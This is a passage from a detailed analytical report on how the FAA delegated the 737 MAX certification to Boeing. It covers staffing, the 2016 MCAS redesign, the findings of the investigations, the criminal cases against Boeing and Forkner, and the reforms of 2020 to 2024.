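| November 2016 | 79 of 91 | 87% | House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure |
| March 2017 | 91 of 91 | 100% | The Columbian |

The Inspector General found that the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 plans, or 32 per cent, by late 2013. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gave a figure of 40 per cent for the early stage of the project, which would be about 35 plans. It counted the plans that the FAA had let Boeing accept, meaning that Boeing's own unit could approve the proposed way of showing compliance. Neither body explains the difference, which could come from the date or the definition. By both counts, the FAA kept most of the plans at first. The review team added that letting a company accept its own plans did not seem to be common practice at the agency.

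None of these percentages measures Boeing's share of the work. The House committee describes 79 of 91 plans as nearly 90 per cent of the FAA's certification tasks, but plans differ in size, and each contains several documents that the FAA can delegate separately. A count of plans therefore can't show whether the FAA kept the most important document. In April 2015, for example, the FAA delegated several documents in the stabiliser plan but kept the safety analysis that covered MCAS.

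Two higher figures are also cited. The Inspector General's 94 per cent covers four manufacturers in 2018, the year after the FAA certified the MAX, so it is not specific to the MAX or to Boeing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, refers to 96 per cent of the MAX's "parts". The counts for the MAX do not support this, because none is 96 per cent on any recorded date and they count plans, not parts. A single plan can cover a whole system, such as the controls for the elevators and stabiliser.

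### The FAA's staff for Boeing

The FAA delegated so much partly because it had few people available to do the work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 45 staff in the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office, the FAA office that supervised the roughly 1,500 people in Boeing's ODA unit. That is one FAA employee for every 33 representatives. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, so each engineer had about 63 representatives to supervise. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports a slightly higher count by the Inspector General of 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, which lowers the ratios to 32 and 60. Both counts come from reviews after the crashes, and staffing may have been somewhat different while the FAA was certifying the MAX.

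The ODA system did not require the FAA to check every representative, so a ratio of 60 to one was not necessarily too high. But the engineers in this office also had to make the findings that the FAA had kept for itself, audit Boeing's unit, and deal with the 747, 767, 777 and 787 as well as the 737. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found only two technical staff assigned to each of these programmes, some of whom were new engineers with limited airworthiness experience.

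An office this small has a strong reason to delegate work, whatever its risk. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that staffing would not limit which work it could keep rather than delegate. A June 2019 memo about a later Boeing project gives more direct evidence. In it, an FAA employee objected that managers were delegating a 787 safety assessment because the agency could not keep up with Boeing's delivery schedule. The House committee, which quotes the memo, found no equally plain statement about MCAS. Still, the FAA delegated both of the main MCAS safety documents to Boeing in the last months before certification, when schedule pressure would have been greatest.

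### The redesign of March 2016

By early 2016 Boeing's test pilots had found that the MAX also handled badly when it approached a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved a new version of MCAS to correct this. The system had been meant for rare, high-speed manoeuvres, but the new version could activate in the conditions of an ordinary flight, at lower speeds and in "1g" flight, when the wings carry only the aircraft's normal weight. It could also move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before.

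The change also made the four-second assumption much more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the original version would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds, before Boeing expected any pilot to react. A pilot's reaction time would therefore have made little difference after one activation. The new version needed about nine seconds to move the full 2.5 degrees. A pilot who reacted after four seconds would have to correct about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought manageable, while a pilot who took ten seconds would have to correct all 2.5.

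According to The Columbian, a revised hazard assessment from 2016 concluded that a false activation of MCAS would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to react, because the pilot could not regain control. Boeing continued to assume a reaction time of four seconds and did not send the revised assessment to the FAA. It also reasoned that several false activations in a row were no worse than one, since the crew would trim the aircraft back to balance after each. In both crashes, MCAS activated repeatedly and the crews could not keep the aircraft in balance.

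The new version of MCAS got through a certification test that might have caught it. Manufacturers must show that pilots can control the aircraft when it is out of trim by the amount the stabiliser would move in three seconds of unwanted movement. Boeing used the ordinary electric trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, so it tested the aircraft at 0.6 degrees out of trim. MCAS's own rate would have given about 0.8 degrees. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in one activation, so even the stricter test would have left most of its range unexamined.

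### Why the documents stayed the same

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing analyzed the safety of Revision C of the MCAS software, which contained only the high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version after C. Neither the certification plans nor the preliminary safety assessment described the wider role of MCAS.

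Teal told the House committee's staff that the plans would have to be updated after a change to MCAS. Boeing left the safety assessment unchanged because it considered high speed the critical case and concluded that adding low speeds could not make matters worse. The argument has some basis in physics, because the same tail movement has more effect at higher airspeed. But the low-speed version could move the tail much further, and in far more common conditions, so Boeing had good reason to check its conclusion with a new analysis.

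The way the FAA handled derivative aircraft also made the omission easier. Many of the MAX's certification documents were revisions of Next Generation documents, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Boeing gave the FAA a summary of its hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and kept the details, including important assumptions, in internal papers. According to Gates, the Inspector General found that the agency depended on manufacturers to identify important differences from earlier models. The FAA was therefore unlikely to notice MCAS unless Boeing identified it as significant.

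The FAA reviewed the MCAS certification after the Lion Air crash and noted in its draft report gaps in what Boeing had provided, but no violation of the rules. The Department of Transportation OIG also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. A manufacturer could apparently quadruple the reach of a flight-control function without updating the safety assessment and still satisfy the FAA that it had complied.

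### Who at the FAA knew

The FAA's test pilots did know about the redesign in the summer of 2016. Boeing planned for them to try the new software in a simulator in June and in the air in July. Their task was to judge how the aircraft handled with MCAS working properly, so they could find that it behaved well near a stall and have no reason to ask what would happen if a single sensor failed.

The engineers responsible for that question did not know about the change. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the Inspector General's finding that Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the change, and that key FAA certification engineers were unaware of it. The people who decided how much training pilots would need were also unaware. They worked in the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which evaluates aircraft from the point of view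 of flight crews. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the redesign, Boeing asked an official in that group to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. The official agreed, believing that MCAS still had its original design.

Boeing denies that it hid anything. It told the House committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now covered low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched it operate in flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications included the new operating range. Gates reports that Boeing's briefings to various FAA staff mentioned the change but minimised its significance. These accounts are compatible, because Boeing could have told several people at the FAA that MCAS worked at lower speeds without giving any one of them a full account that included the sensor arrangement, the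 new limit of 2.5 degrees and the assumption about reaction times. The FAA's test pilots could also have alerted its safety engineers, but the agency had no reliable way to ensure that they did.

The FAA and manufacturers usually brought such information together in an issue paper, a document in which they settle how a difficult or unusual feature will meet the rules. The FAA and Boeing produced 88 for the MAX, including four on flight controls, but none specifically on MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood the system, and that the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators. If that happened, pilots pulling back on the column could be unable to raise the nose.

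### The last two safety documents

The FAA kept approval of the two main MCAS safety documents until shortly before certification. Boeing submitted a revision of the first, the stabiliser safety analysis, in November 2016. In December the FAA accepted the submission and delegated approval of the revision to Boeing's ODA unit. The second document covered the autopilot and the flight-control computer, which ran the MCAS software. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a revision of this document because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The Columbian reports that the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment and recommended this kind of delegation did not know that MCAS had become more powerful.

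Keeping both documents for two more months would have helped the FAA catch the problem only if it had also questioned the people who designed MCAS, as it eventually did in January 2019, after the first MAX had crashed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. But it also found that FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which sensor signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. An engineer who read them carefully in February 2017 could still have approved them. Several of the agency's certification engineers told the Inspector General that nobody had given them a full picture of MCAS before January 2019.

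## What the investigations blamed, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, accident investigators, foreign regulators, auditors and congressional staff examined the 737 MAX. They largely agreed on MCAS's role in both crashes, but disagreed about why the FAA had certified the design and how much delegation contributed to that decision. They also set out to answer different questions and read different documents.

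| Inquiry | Who carried it out | What they worked from |
|---|---|---|
| US safety recommendations, September 2019 | National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Its part in both accident investigations, on behalf of the country that built the aircraft |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, October 2019 | Officials from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities | Briefings by the FAA and Boeing, and two weeks with Boeing's certification documents |
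| Lion Air accident report, October 2019 | Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee | Flight recorders, wreckage and maintenance records |
| Special Committee report, January 2020 | A panel chosen by the US transportation secretary | Meetings with the FAA, manufacturers and others in aviation |
| Ethiopian Airlines interim report, March 2020 | The accident bureau of Ethiopia's Ministry of Transport | Flight recorders, wreckage and maintenance records |
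| House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, September 2020 | The committee's Democratic staff | Nearly 550,000 pages from Boeing, more than 42,000 from the FAA, two dozen interviews, and whistleblowers |
| Department of Transportation OIG, June 2020 and February 2021 | The department's own auditors | FAA and Boeing records, and interviews |

Few of these groups were completely independent. Ali Bahrami, the FAA official who commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had earlier run the FAA directorate in charge of certifying the 787, although the FAA's members on the review team had not worked on the MAX certification. The Ethiopian government owns Ethiopian Airlines and runs the bureau that investigated its crash. The Inspector General's auditors belong to the same department as the FAA, although the law protects their independence.

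One party's staff wrote the House report. They complained that the Department of Transportation was slow to hand over records and did not seem to have handed over all of them. They had about 13 pages from Boeing for every page from the FAA, so their account of Boeing's internal discussions is better documented than their account of the FAA's.

### The accident investigators

The Indonesian investigators traced the Lion Air crash to a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor that a Florida company had miscalibrated. A mechanic fitted it the day before the accident. On the next flight MCAS activated, and the two pilots struggled to control the aircraft. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They reached Jakarta safely, but the captain did not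 record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next crew did not know about the fault when it recurred, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

In their final report, the investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the faulty repair and the incomplete log as well as the reliance on a single sensor, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond, and the absence of MCAS from the manuals. They also asked the FAA to review how it decides on its own involvement in a project and how it learns of design changes. They treated delegation as something to check and did not list it as a cause.

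The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problems before its last flight. Its left sensor began giving false readings after a normal take-off, and MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. The Ethiopian bureau blamed MCAS in its final report, published in December 2022. The NTSB and France's accident bureau objected that the report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Even if they are right, this does little to defend the certification, because Boeing's safety case relied on crews responding correctly and mistakes by an ordinary airline crew are evidence against it.

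The NTSB made seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted manufacturers to consider how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots, and the FAA to develop better ways of testing assumptions about pilots' behaviour. The weaknesses it identified don't depend on who makes the finding of compliance, so they could have produced the same aircraft even if civil servants had done all the certification work.

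### The Special Committee and the House report

Elaine Chao, then transportation secretary, set up the Special Committee in 2019 to review how the FAA certifies aircraft. Its leaders were Darren McDew, a retired air force general, and Lee Moak, a former president of the largest US pilots' union. The committee reported in January 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. It also recommended improvements, including requiring manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and reducing hazards. It concluded that the MAX would have been no safer if the FAA had certified it as a new type.

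The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was much harsher eight months later. It described "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and blamed regulatory capture, meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it regulated. The committee also said that the ODA structure creates inherent conflicts of interest for the authorized representatives.

It also put more weight on commercial pressure. Managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to save money. The following year, managers turned down an engineer's request for a computed airspeed reading to compare with the measured one, because of the cost and the risk that pilots would need simulator training.

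The two reports partly address different questions. The Special Committee assessed a system that had certified many aircraft for many companies, while the House staff sought to explain one disaster. Delegation could work in most cases and still have failed at Boeing, so evidence for one conclusion doesn't disprove the other.

However, the House staff found evidence that weakens the Special Committee's conclusion about a new type certificate. Since 1982, new airliner designs have commonly had an integrated alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner family without one. The FAA excused the MAX from the requirement to have one because Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. The rules allow this exception for changes to an existing design. The House staff think the system might have reduced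 the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

The Special Committee still had a point about MCAS itself, because Boeing would also have written the safety assessment for a new type, probably with the same assumptions about pilots. The FAA certified the 787 as a new type with batteries that later caught fire.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a position between these. It concluded that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently involved, but that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The House committee would probably accept most of this. It asked for better training of representatives, closer supervision, and clear channels to the FAA. None of the inquiries asked Congress to abolish delegation, and the dispute was mainly about whether the existing controls worked.

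The Inspector General issued two reports on that question. Department of Transportation OIG (2020) set out a timeline and made no recommendations. The second report, from February 2021, made 14, and the FAA agreed to all of them. The auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not ensure that its staff were adequately independent. Peter DeFazio said that these findings mirrored those of his own investigation (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report*, 2021).

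That is mostly true, but the finding that Boeing largely followed the procedures also rules out an easy remedy. If Boeing had broken them to get MCAS approved, the FAA could have kept the procedures and punished Boeing. As it is, another company could repeat the same steps and get a similar result. This is hard to reconcile with the Special Committee's confidence in the system. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had said in 2019 that as aircraft systems grow more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, regulations can't cover every situation, so a compliant aircraft may not be safe.

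### Comparing the explanations

Several bodies found signs of conflict of interest, the explanation that bears most directly on delegation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that FAA interviews with Boeing's representatives had led to a finding about undue pressure. According to the Inspector General's timeline, excerpted in FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems*, the FAA took formal compliance action in November 2018 because of concerns about pressure at several Boeing sites. A later Senate Commerce Committee document describes a whistleblower named Kucera, who had to carry out engine conformity tests for the FAA while preparing General Electric engines to pass them.

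By August 2021, the FAA office that supervised Boeing held a view similar to the House committee's. Its acting manager, Ian Won, wrote that Boeing's culture appeared to hamper open communication with the FAA. He judged that the company's structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

It is harder to show that this conflict caused the failure over MCAS. The House committee documented four cases in which representatives on the MAX programme failed to serve the FAA's interests. In the committee's summaries, the representatives mostly agreed with colleagues or kept quiet, and managers did not order them to approve something they thought unsafe. The committee accepts that some of them broke no rule, and that representatives had no specific duty to report their concerns. Engineers with no ties to Boeing might have been more willing to speak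 up, but they would still have needed to recognise the danger and know whom to tell.

The evidence is stronger that information failed to reach the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and the Inspector General all found that the agency did not properly understand MCAS when it certified the MAX. The House committee also found that no central authority within the FAA oversaw the whole certification, which helps explain why the agency's safety engineers did not learn what its test pilots knew. This diagnosis fits the facts well, but it leaves open why the information didn't reach the FAA. Poor procedures, pressure on representatives and deliberate concealment could each have prevented it.

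A shortage of FAA engineers probably made the problem worse. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 24 engineers in the office supervising Boeing, only six of them senior. It thought the shortage "may have contributed" to the small number of specialists who worked on the MAX. The caution seems right, since a larger staff reading the same incomplete documents might still have missed the danger.

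The House committee went further than the other investigators and accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It also kept delivering aircraft even though it knew that, on most of them, the alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work. The FAA-approved design included the alert, so every aircraft needed a working one.

For MCAS, the clearest evidence of intent is in the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, which include a warning that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". In September 2020, Boeing told the committee that the meeting had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee pointed out that Boeing had left out the rest of the record, according to which employees would describe the software differently to outsiders.

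Other omissions are harder to classify. Six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 mentioned the test pilot's slow response in the simulator in 2012, which the pilot had considered catastrophic. The committee calls Boeing's silence about the test inexcusable but acknowledges that no rule required the company to report it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not determine how much Boeing had told the FAA in person, because its members did not have access to the contents of the briefings.

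Boeing said it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about pilots, which turned out to be wrong. Its simulator test undermines this defence because it gave Boeing a specific reason to doubt the assumptions. But the FAA's guidance contained the same reaction times, so an FAA engineer who reviewed MCAS without help from Boeing's ODA might have accepted them too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more optimistic about FAA involvement, but it could only offer an informed opinion about what that involvement would have changed.

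On 7 November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with a runaway stabiliser. The agency made this decision itself, and by then it knew that one false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly. It still relied on pilots to overcome the fault, and the Ethiopian crew crashed four months later. This suggests that Boeing and the FAA shared a belief about pilots that a more independent representative would not necessarily have questioned. It is only limited evidence, because the order was an emergency measure and FAA engineers did not get a full account of MCAS until January 2019.

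### Pressure on the FAA's own engineers

The House committee also found cases in which FAA engineers objected and their managers sided with Boeing. The best documented case on the MAX concerns the rudder cables. FAA rules require precautions against an engine breaking apart and throwing fragments through the aircraft. In 1989, fragments from the tail engine of a DC-10 cut its hydraulic lines, and 112 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa. While certifying the previous generation of the 737 in 1997, the FAA warned Boeing that new engines or more thrust would lead the agency to review the protection of the flight controls.

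Although the MAX had new engines, FAA managers offered Boeing a way in 2016 to establish compliance without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree. The dispute went to a four-member oversight board, which set up a panel of four more engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel concluded that the managers' approach did not meet the minimum level of safety in the regulations, and the board supported that conclusion.

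The manager responsible for the final decision replied that the FAA had considered the advice and had followed all its rules, orders and procedures. The aircraft therefore counted as compliant. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, who had recommended otherwise. The committee accepted that managers may overrule their staff, but it found no substantive answer to the engineers' concerns.

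A similar dispute arose over lightning protection on the 787. More than half of that aircraft is carbon-fibre composite, which conducts electricity poorly. Boeing had therefore put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current from a lightning strike and keep it from igniting the fuel. Boeing stopped using the foil in late 2018 and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. On 22 February 2019, the FAA office supervising Boeing rejected the new design because of the risk of fire. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision one week later.

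One FAA official told the committee's staff that Boeing was gaming the system by building so many wings that a refusal would become very expensive. Bahrami disagreed, saying that manufacturers could produce whatever they liked at their own financial risk, as long as they got approval before delivering it. Boeing did wait for approval before delivering these aircraft. But its financial risk was also the source of the pressure on the FAA managers, so Bahrami's answer does not really address the complaint.

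These two cases don't prove that the engineers were right, since the committee cites no accident caused by either decision. The 787's batteries are better evidence. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who also sat on the rudder-cable board, testified that a colleague had proposed a steel container for the batteries during certification. Managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's ODA, which decided that none was necessary. After the fires in 2013, the FAA required a steel container with a vent to the outside.

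Taking work back from a manufacturer's representatives may not be enough if FAA managers give way to the manufacturer. The FAA had plenty of its own engineers who understood the rudder cable problem. Hiring more of them would not have changed the outcome unless managers had to answer their objections.

A survey suggests that many FAA staff recognised this pattern. In the months after the second crash, the FAA had MITRE, a non-profit that runs federal research centres, survey its aviation safety employees. Only 1,814 of the 7,147 answered. Of the respondents in aircraft certification, 56 per cent thought outside pressure, for example from industry, interfered with safety decisions, and 54 per cent thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. One employee described meetings with Boeing as "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons" (toy guns that fire foam darts).

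People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, and the survey followed two disasters. But if a quarter of certification staff responded, as in the organisation as a whole, at least one in seven of all certification staff saw outside pressure interfering with safety, even if every non-respondent would have disagreed. Respondents were also selective in their criticism. Across the whole safety organisation, 71 per cent thought that their immediate manager supported safety and 69 per cent were comfortable reporting concerns, but 49 per cent believed that nobody would address their concerns. MITRE attributed the central problem to senior leaders and their response to industry pressure.

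The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by Republican Roger Wicker, spent twenty months on a separate investigation that began with whistleblowers. Its staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which the original certification had misjudged. The staff also reported that FAA leaders may have obstructed the Inspector General's review, which raises the question of whether the Inspector General saw everything. The staff's findings make it harder to dismiss the House report as a partisan attack on the FAA.

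The Inspector General later examined why the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the crashes. According to The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges*, the agency wanted more conclusive data before grounding the aircraft, although engineers had raised concerns.

### The criminal cases

On 7 January 2021, the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to postpone the prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. The group decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation for airlines. Of the rest, $500 million was for the victims' families and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

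The Justice Department's account of Boeing was much milder than the House committee's. The department said that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers did not facilitate it. The charge concerned what the pilots told the FAA about training, not the compliance findings that Boeing's representatives made, so it fits with the Inspector General's finding that Boeing had followed the certification process.

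One of the two pilots was Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who had asked the FAA in March 2016 to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021. Prosecutors relied on messages from November 2016, in which Forkner told a colleague that MCAS was activating at low speed in a simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that the government wanted a scapegoat. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed two of the six counts. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted Forkner of the other four after deliberating for less than two hours.

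No one else stood trial over the certification of the MAX. A fraud conviction requires proof of what a particular person knew and intended, and at Boeing the knowledge was spread among engineers, test pilots, technical pilots and managers. The approval of the redesign and the request to change the manual came about three hours apart, and the House committee could not even establish whether they were coordinated.

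The case against Boeing lasted much longer. In May 2024, a few months after a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight, the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the government would choose an independent monitor for the company. In May 2025, the department agreed to drop the charge in return for payments and investments of about $1.1 billion, including another $444.5 million for the families. Many relatives objected, but O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed for public safety but that the court had no power to reject it.

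## Reform, relapse and the return of powers to Boeing, 2020 to 2026

The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* became law on 27 December 2020, eleven days before the Justice Department charged Boeing. The U.S. Congress kept the ODA programme and tried to correct what had gone wrong.

| What went wrong on the MAX | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing chose the FAA's representatives without needing the agency's agreement | The FAA must approve each new member of the unit and check the qualifications of existing ones |
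| Boeing managers and advisers relayed questions between representatives and FAA experts | Neither Boeing nor the FAA may stop members from contacting FAA staff, and the FAA must assign advisers to members who make findings |
| The FAA delegated the main MCAS safety documents without understanding the system | The FAA must validate assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical features |
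| Boeing did not update its safety assessment after the redesign | New rules must require an updated assessment for every significant change, with the underlying data |
| Different FAA staff knew different things about MCAS | A team of specialists must advise on each new airliner type, and the FAA must answer its recommendations in writing |
| FAA managers overruled their engineers without a substantive answer | FAA employees can appeal certification decisions and must receive written reasons |
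| The FAA had too few engineers | Congress authorised $27 million a year from 2021 to 2023 to recruit and keep technical staff |

Two of these provisions revive parts of the system that ODA replaced. Boeing's representatives, whom the Act calls unit members, now need the FAA's approval and have a contact there to advise them, as the old designated engineering representatives did. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the FAA must brief two congressional committees on the approvals twice a year until September 2028. A 2024 law set a deadline for unit members to complete ethics training, which they must take annually, according to the U.S. Code's *49 U.S.C. · Chapter 447*.

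### Disclosure and critical features

The disclosure provisions fit MCAS closely. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that operates a safety-critical function, or changes the aircraft's flight path, without a command from the pilots. It must also disclose any handling problem that breaks the rules unless software corrects it, and any later design change that would materially alter the information it has disclosed. The FAA must check at several points in the project whether a system has become novel or unusual. The pilots' manuals must describe these automatic systems and explain what to do when they fail, so an FAA official could no longer agree to leave MCAS out, as one did in March 2016.

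Most of these duties depend on what a system does, so a company can't escape them by deciding that a failure would be minor. The restriction on delegation instead covers features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, alone or in combination with other failures. Boeing had applied the limit for hazardous failures to MCAS, so the restriction would probably have covered it. But the FAA may delegate the finding once it has validated the assumptions about human behaviour, and it may delegate routine tasks without validating them.

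Validation would have helped with MCAS only if the FAA had questioned the four-second reaction time, which came from its own guidance. Congress addressed this by ordering the agency to write rules requiring manufacturers to assume realistic response times.

A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Boeing paid $12 million in its 2015 settlement, a tiny sum compared with its profits. The penalty for individuals may worry people more, since the FAA must revoke the airline pilot's licence of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters on a manufacturer's behalf.

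### A narrow ban on interference

The Act also makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. The supervisor personally faces a civil penalty for each violation. Interference includes "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would think were intended as improper influence. It also includes giving the member other duties that conflict with the FAA work.

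A manager who threatens an inspector to get a signature clearly breaks this law, but one who says nothing and gives the inspector a smaller pay rise the following year may not. Another section of the Act forbids manufacturers to dismiss employees, or discriminate against them in pay, for giving the company or the government information about safety violations. But to use it, the inspector would have to connect the smaller rise to a particular disclosure.

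Members must report interference to an office that Boeing designates. That office investigates and sends the case and its findings to the FAA, so the FAA may not hear of a complaint until Boeing has formed a view. Members can now also go directly to the FAA, which was much harder under the reporting lines of the MAX years.

The protections for the FAA's own engineers have a similar limit. An official who privately discusses an appeal with the manufacturer must disclose the conversation, but the agency's senior safety official decides the appeal. The FAA's Administrator, but not a court, may review that decision. Under this procedure, the specialists who objected to the MAX's rudder cables would have received written reasons but could still have lost. The Act also bars bonuses to FAA staff for issuing certificates on schedule.

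### Boeing's reorganisation

Boeing began its own changes before the Act, and the FAA expert panel that the Act required later compiled a timeline of them. In 2019 the company placed all its engineers under its chief engineer instead of having them report through their business units. It also opened an internal website, Speak Up, where employees could report concerns confidentially. In 2021 it separated the management of the ODA unit from the design engineers and business units. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral third party, to advise unit members on concerns about their work.

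Executives' pay changed less. Boeing made product safety one measure in its annual bonus formula, but the panel calculated that it accounted for only about 4 per cent of the 2022 award.

The FAA doubted that Boeing's changes were sufficient. In 2021 it fined the company $1.2 million for structuring the ODA unit improperly and pressuring members to speed up approvals, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks*. In May 2022 Ian Won, the FAA manager who had criticised Boeing's structure the previous August, renewed its ODA for three years instead of the standard five. In his letter, which Senator Maria Cantwell quotes in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), he listed interference and independence among the matters the FAA would review. Won expected the agency to confirm that Boeing's improvements were working before renewing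 the authorisation again.

### Why pay and layoffs still mattered

The Act gave the FAA 30 days to convene the expert panel. The agency appointed the members in January 2023, about two years late, and they first met that March. The law provided for 24 members, including independent experts and representatives of NASA, the FAA, trade unions, airlines and other companies with an ODA. At least 18 had to support a recommendation before the panel could include it, so no single interest group could have passed one alone.

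The members reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. They also conducted over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with FAA staff and with people ranging from assembly workers to a member of Boeing's board. In February 2024 they published 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

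The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But retaliation was still possible, especially through salaries and furlough rankings, which help decide who loses work when a company cuts back.

Boeing had given the engineers in the ODA unit new supervisors, but some engineers had little or no contact with them and still reported to their old ones. The procedures that the panel reviewed also described the old structure. Every year Boeing audited how well each engineer had done their work for the FAA, and the company supervisor who took part in the audit also had authority over the engineer's pay and career. An engineer who had delayed a project could therefore need a good assessment from a supervisor who wanted it finished.

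Some members said their managers had started treating them differently or had given them new assignments they had not asked for. The panel also mentions limited career growth as a possible consequence of an unwelcome decision. A manager can do all of this without making a threat, and any particular case could have an innocent explanation. The ban on "blatant or egregious" behaviour will therefore miss much of what members have reason to fear.

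The channels for complaints had a similar weakness. Managers who set salaries could also be assigned to investigate safety reports, including those from their own part of the company. Many employees did not trust Speak Up to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their manager about a problem. That can work well for reporting a faulty part, but it is much less useful for a complaint about the manager.

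Greater independence also hindered communication. Some unit members and their colleagues had become reluctant to discuss compliance with each other, and a heated discussion could look like interference. In some parts of Boeing, engineers in the unit could not openly exchange information with designers during development. This is a serious drawback if Downer is right that regulators delegate in order to use engineers' tacit knowledge.

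The panel wanted Boeing to make clear that members may mentor colleagues and help them develop a showing of compliance. This would preserve the exchange of knowledge, but a member who helped write a showing might later have to judge whether it was adequate. Boeing would need to keep those two jobs separate, which is harder with fewer experienced engineers. The unit had just over 1,000 people, down from about 1,500 in 2019. The panel considered this enough, but many of the most experienced members had left or retired during the pandemic. Those who remained had more delegated work and less time to train others.

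FAA managers could also undermine the representatives. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. In these cases Boeing's employees had apparently been stricter than the FAA's managers. The panel also heard that FAA staff sometimes asked unit members about matters outside their delegated work, such as Boeing's control of its suppliers, which put the members in the awkward position of reporting on their employer.

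The panel convincingly described how retaliation could happen and gave examples, but it did not count cases, so its report doesn't show how common retaliation was. The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether the reforms were working, but Boeing supplied none. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more cautious.

### Slow answers to complaints

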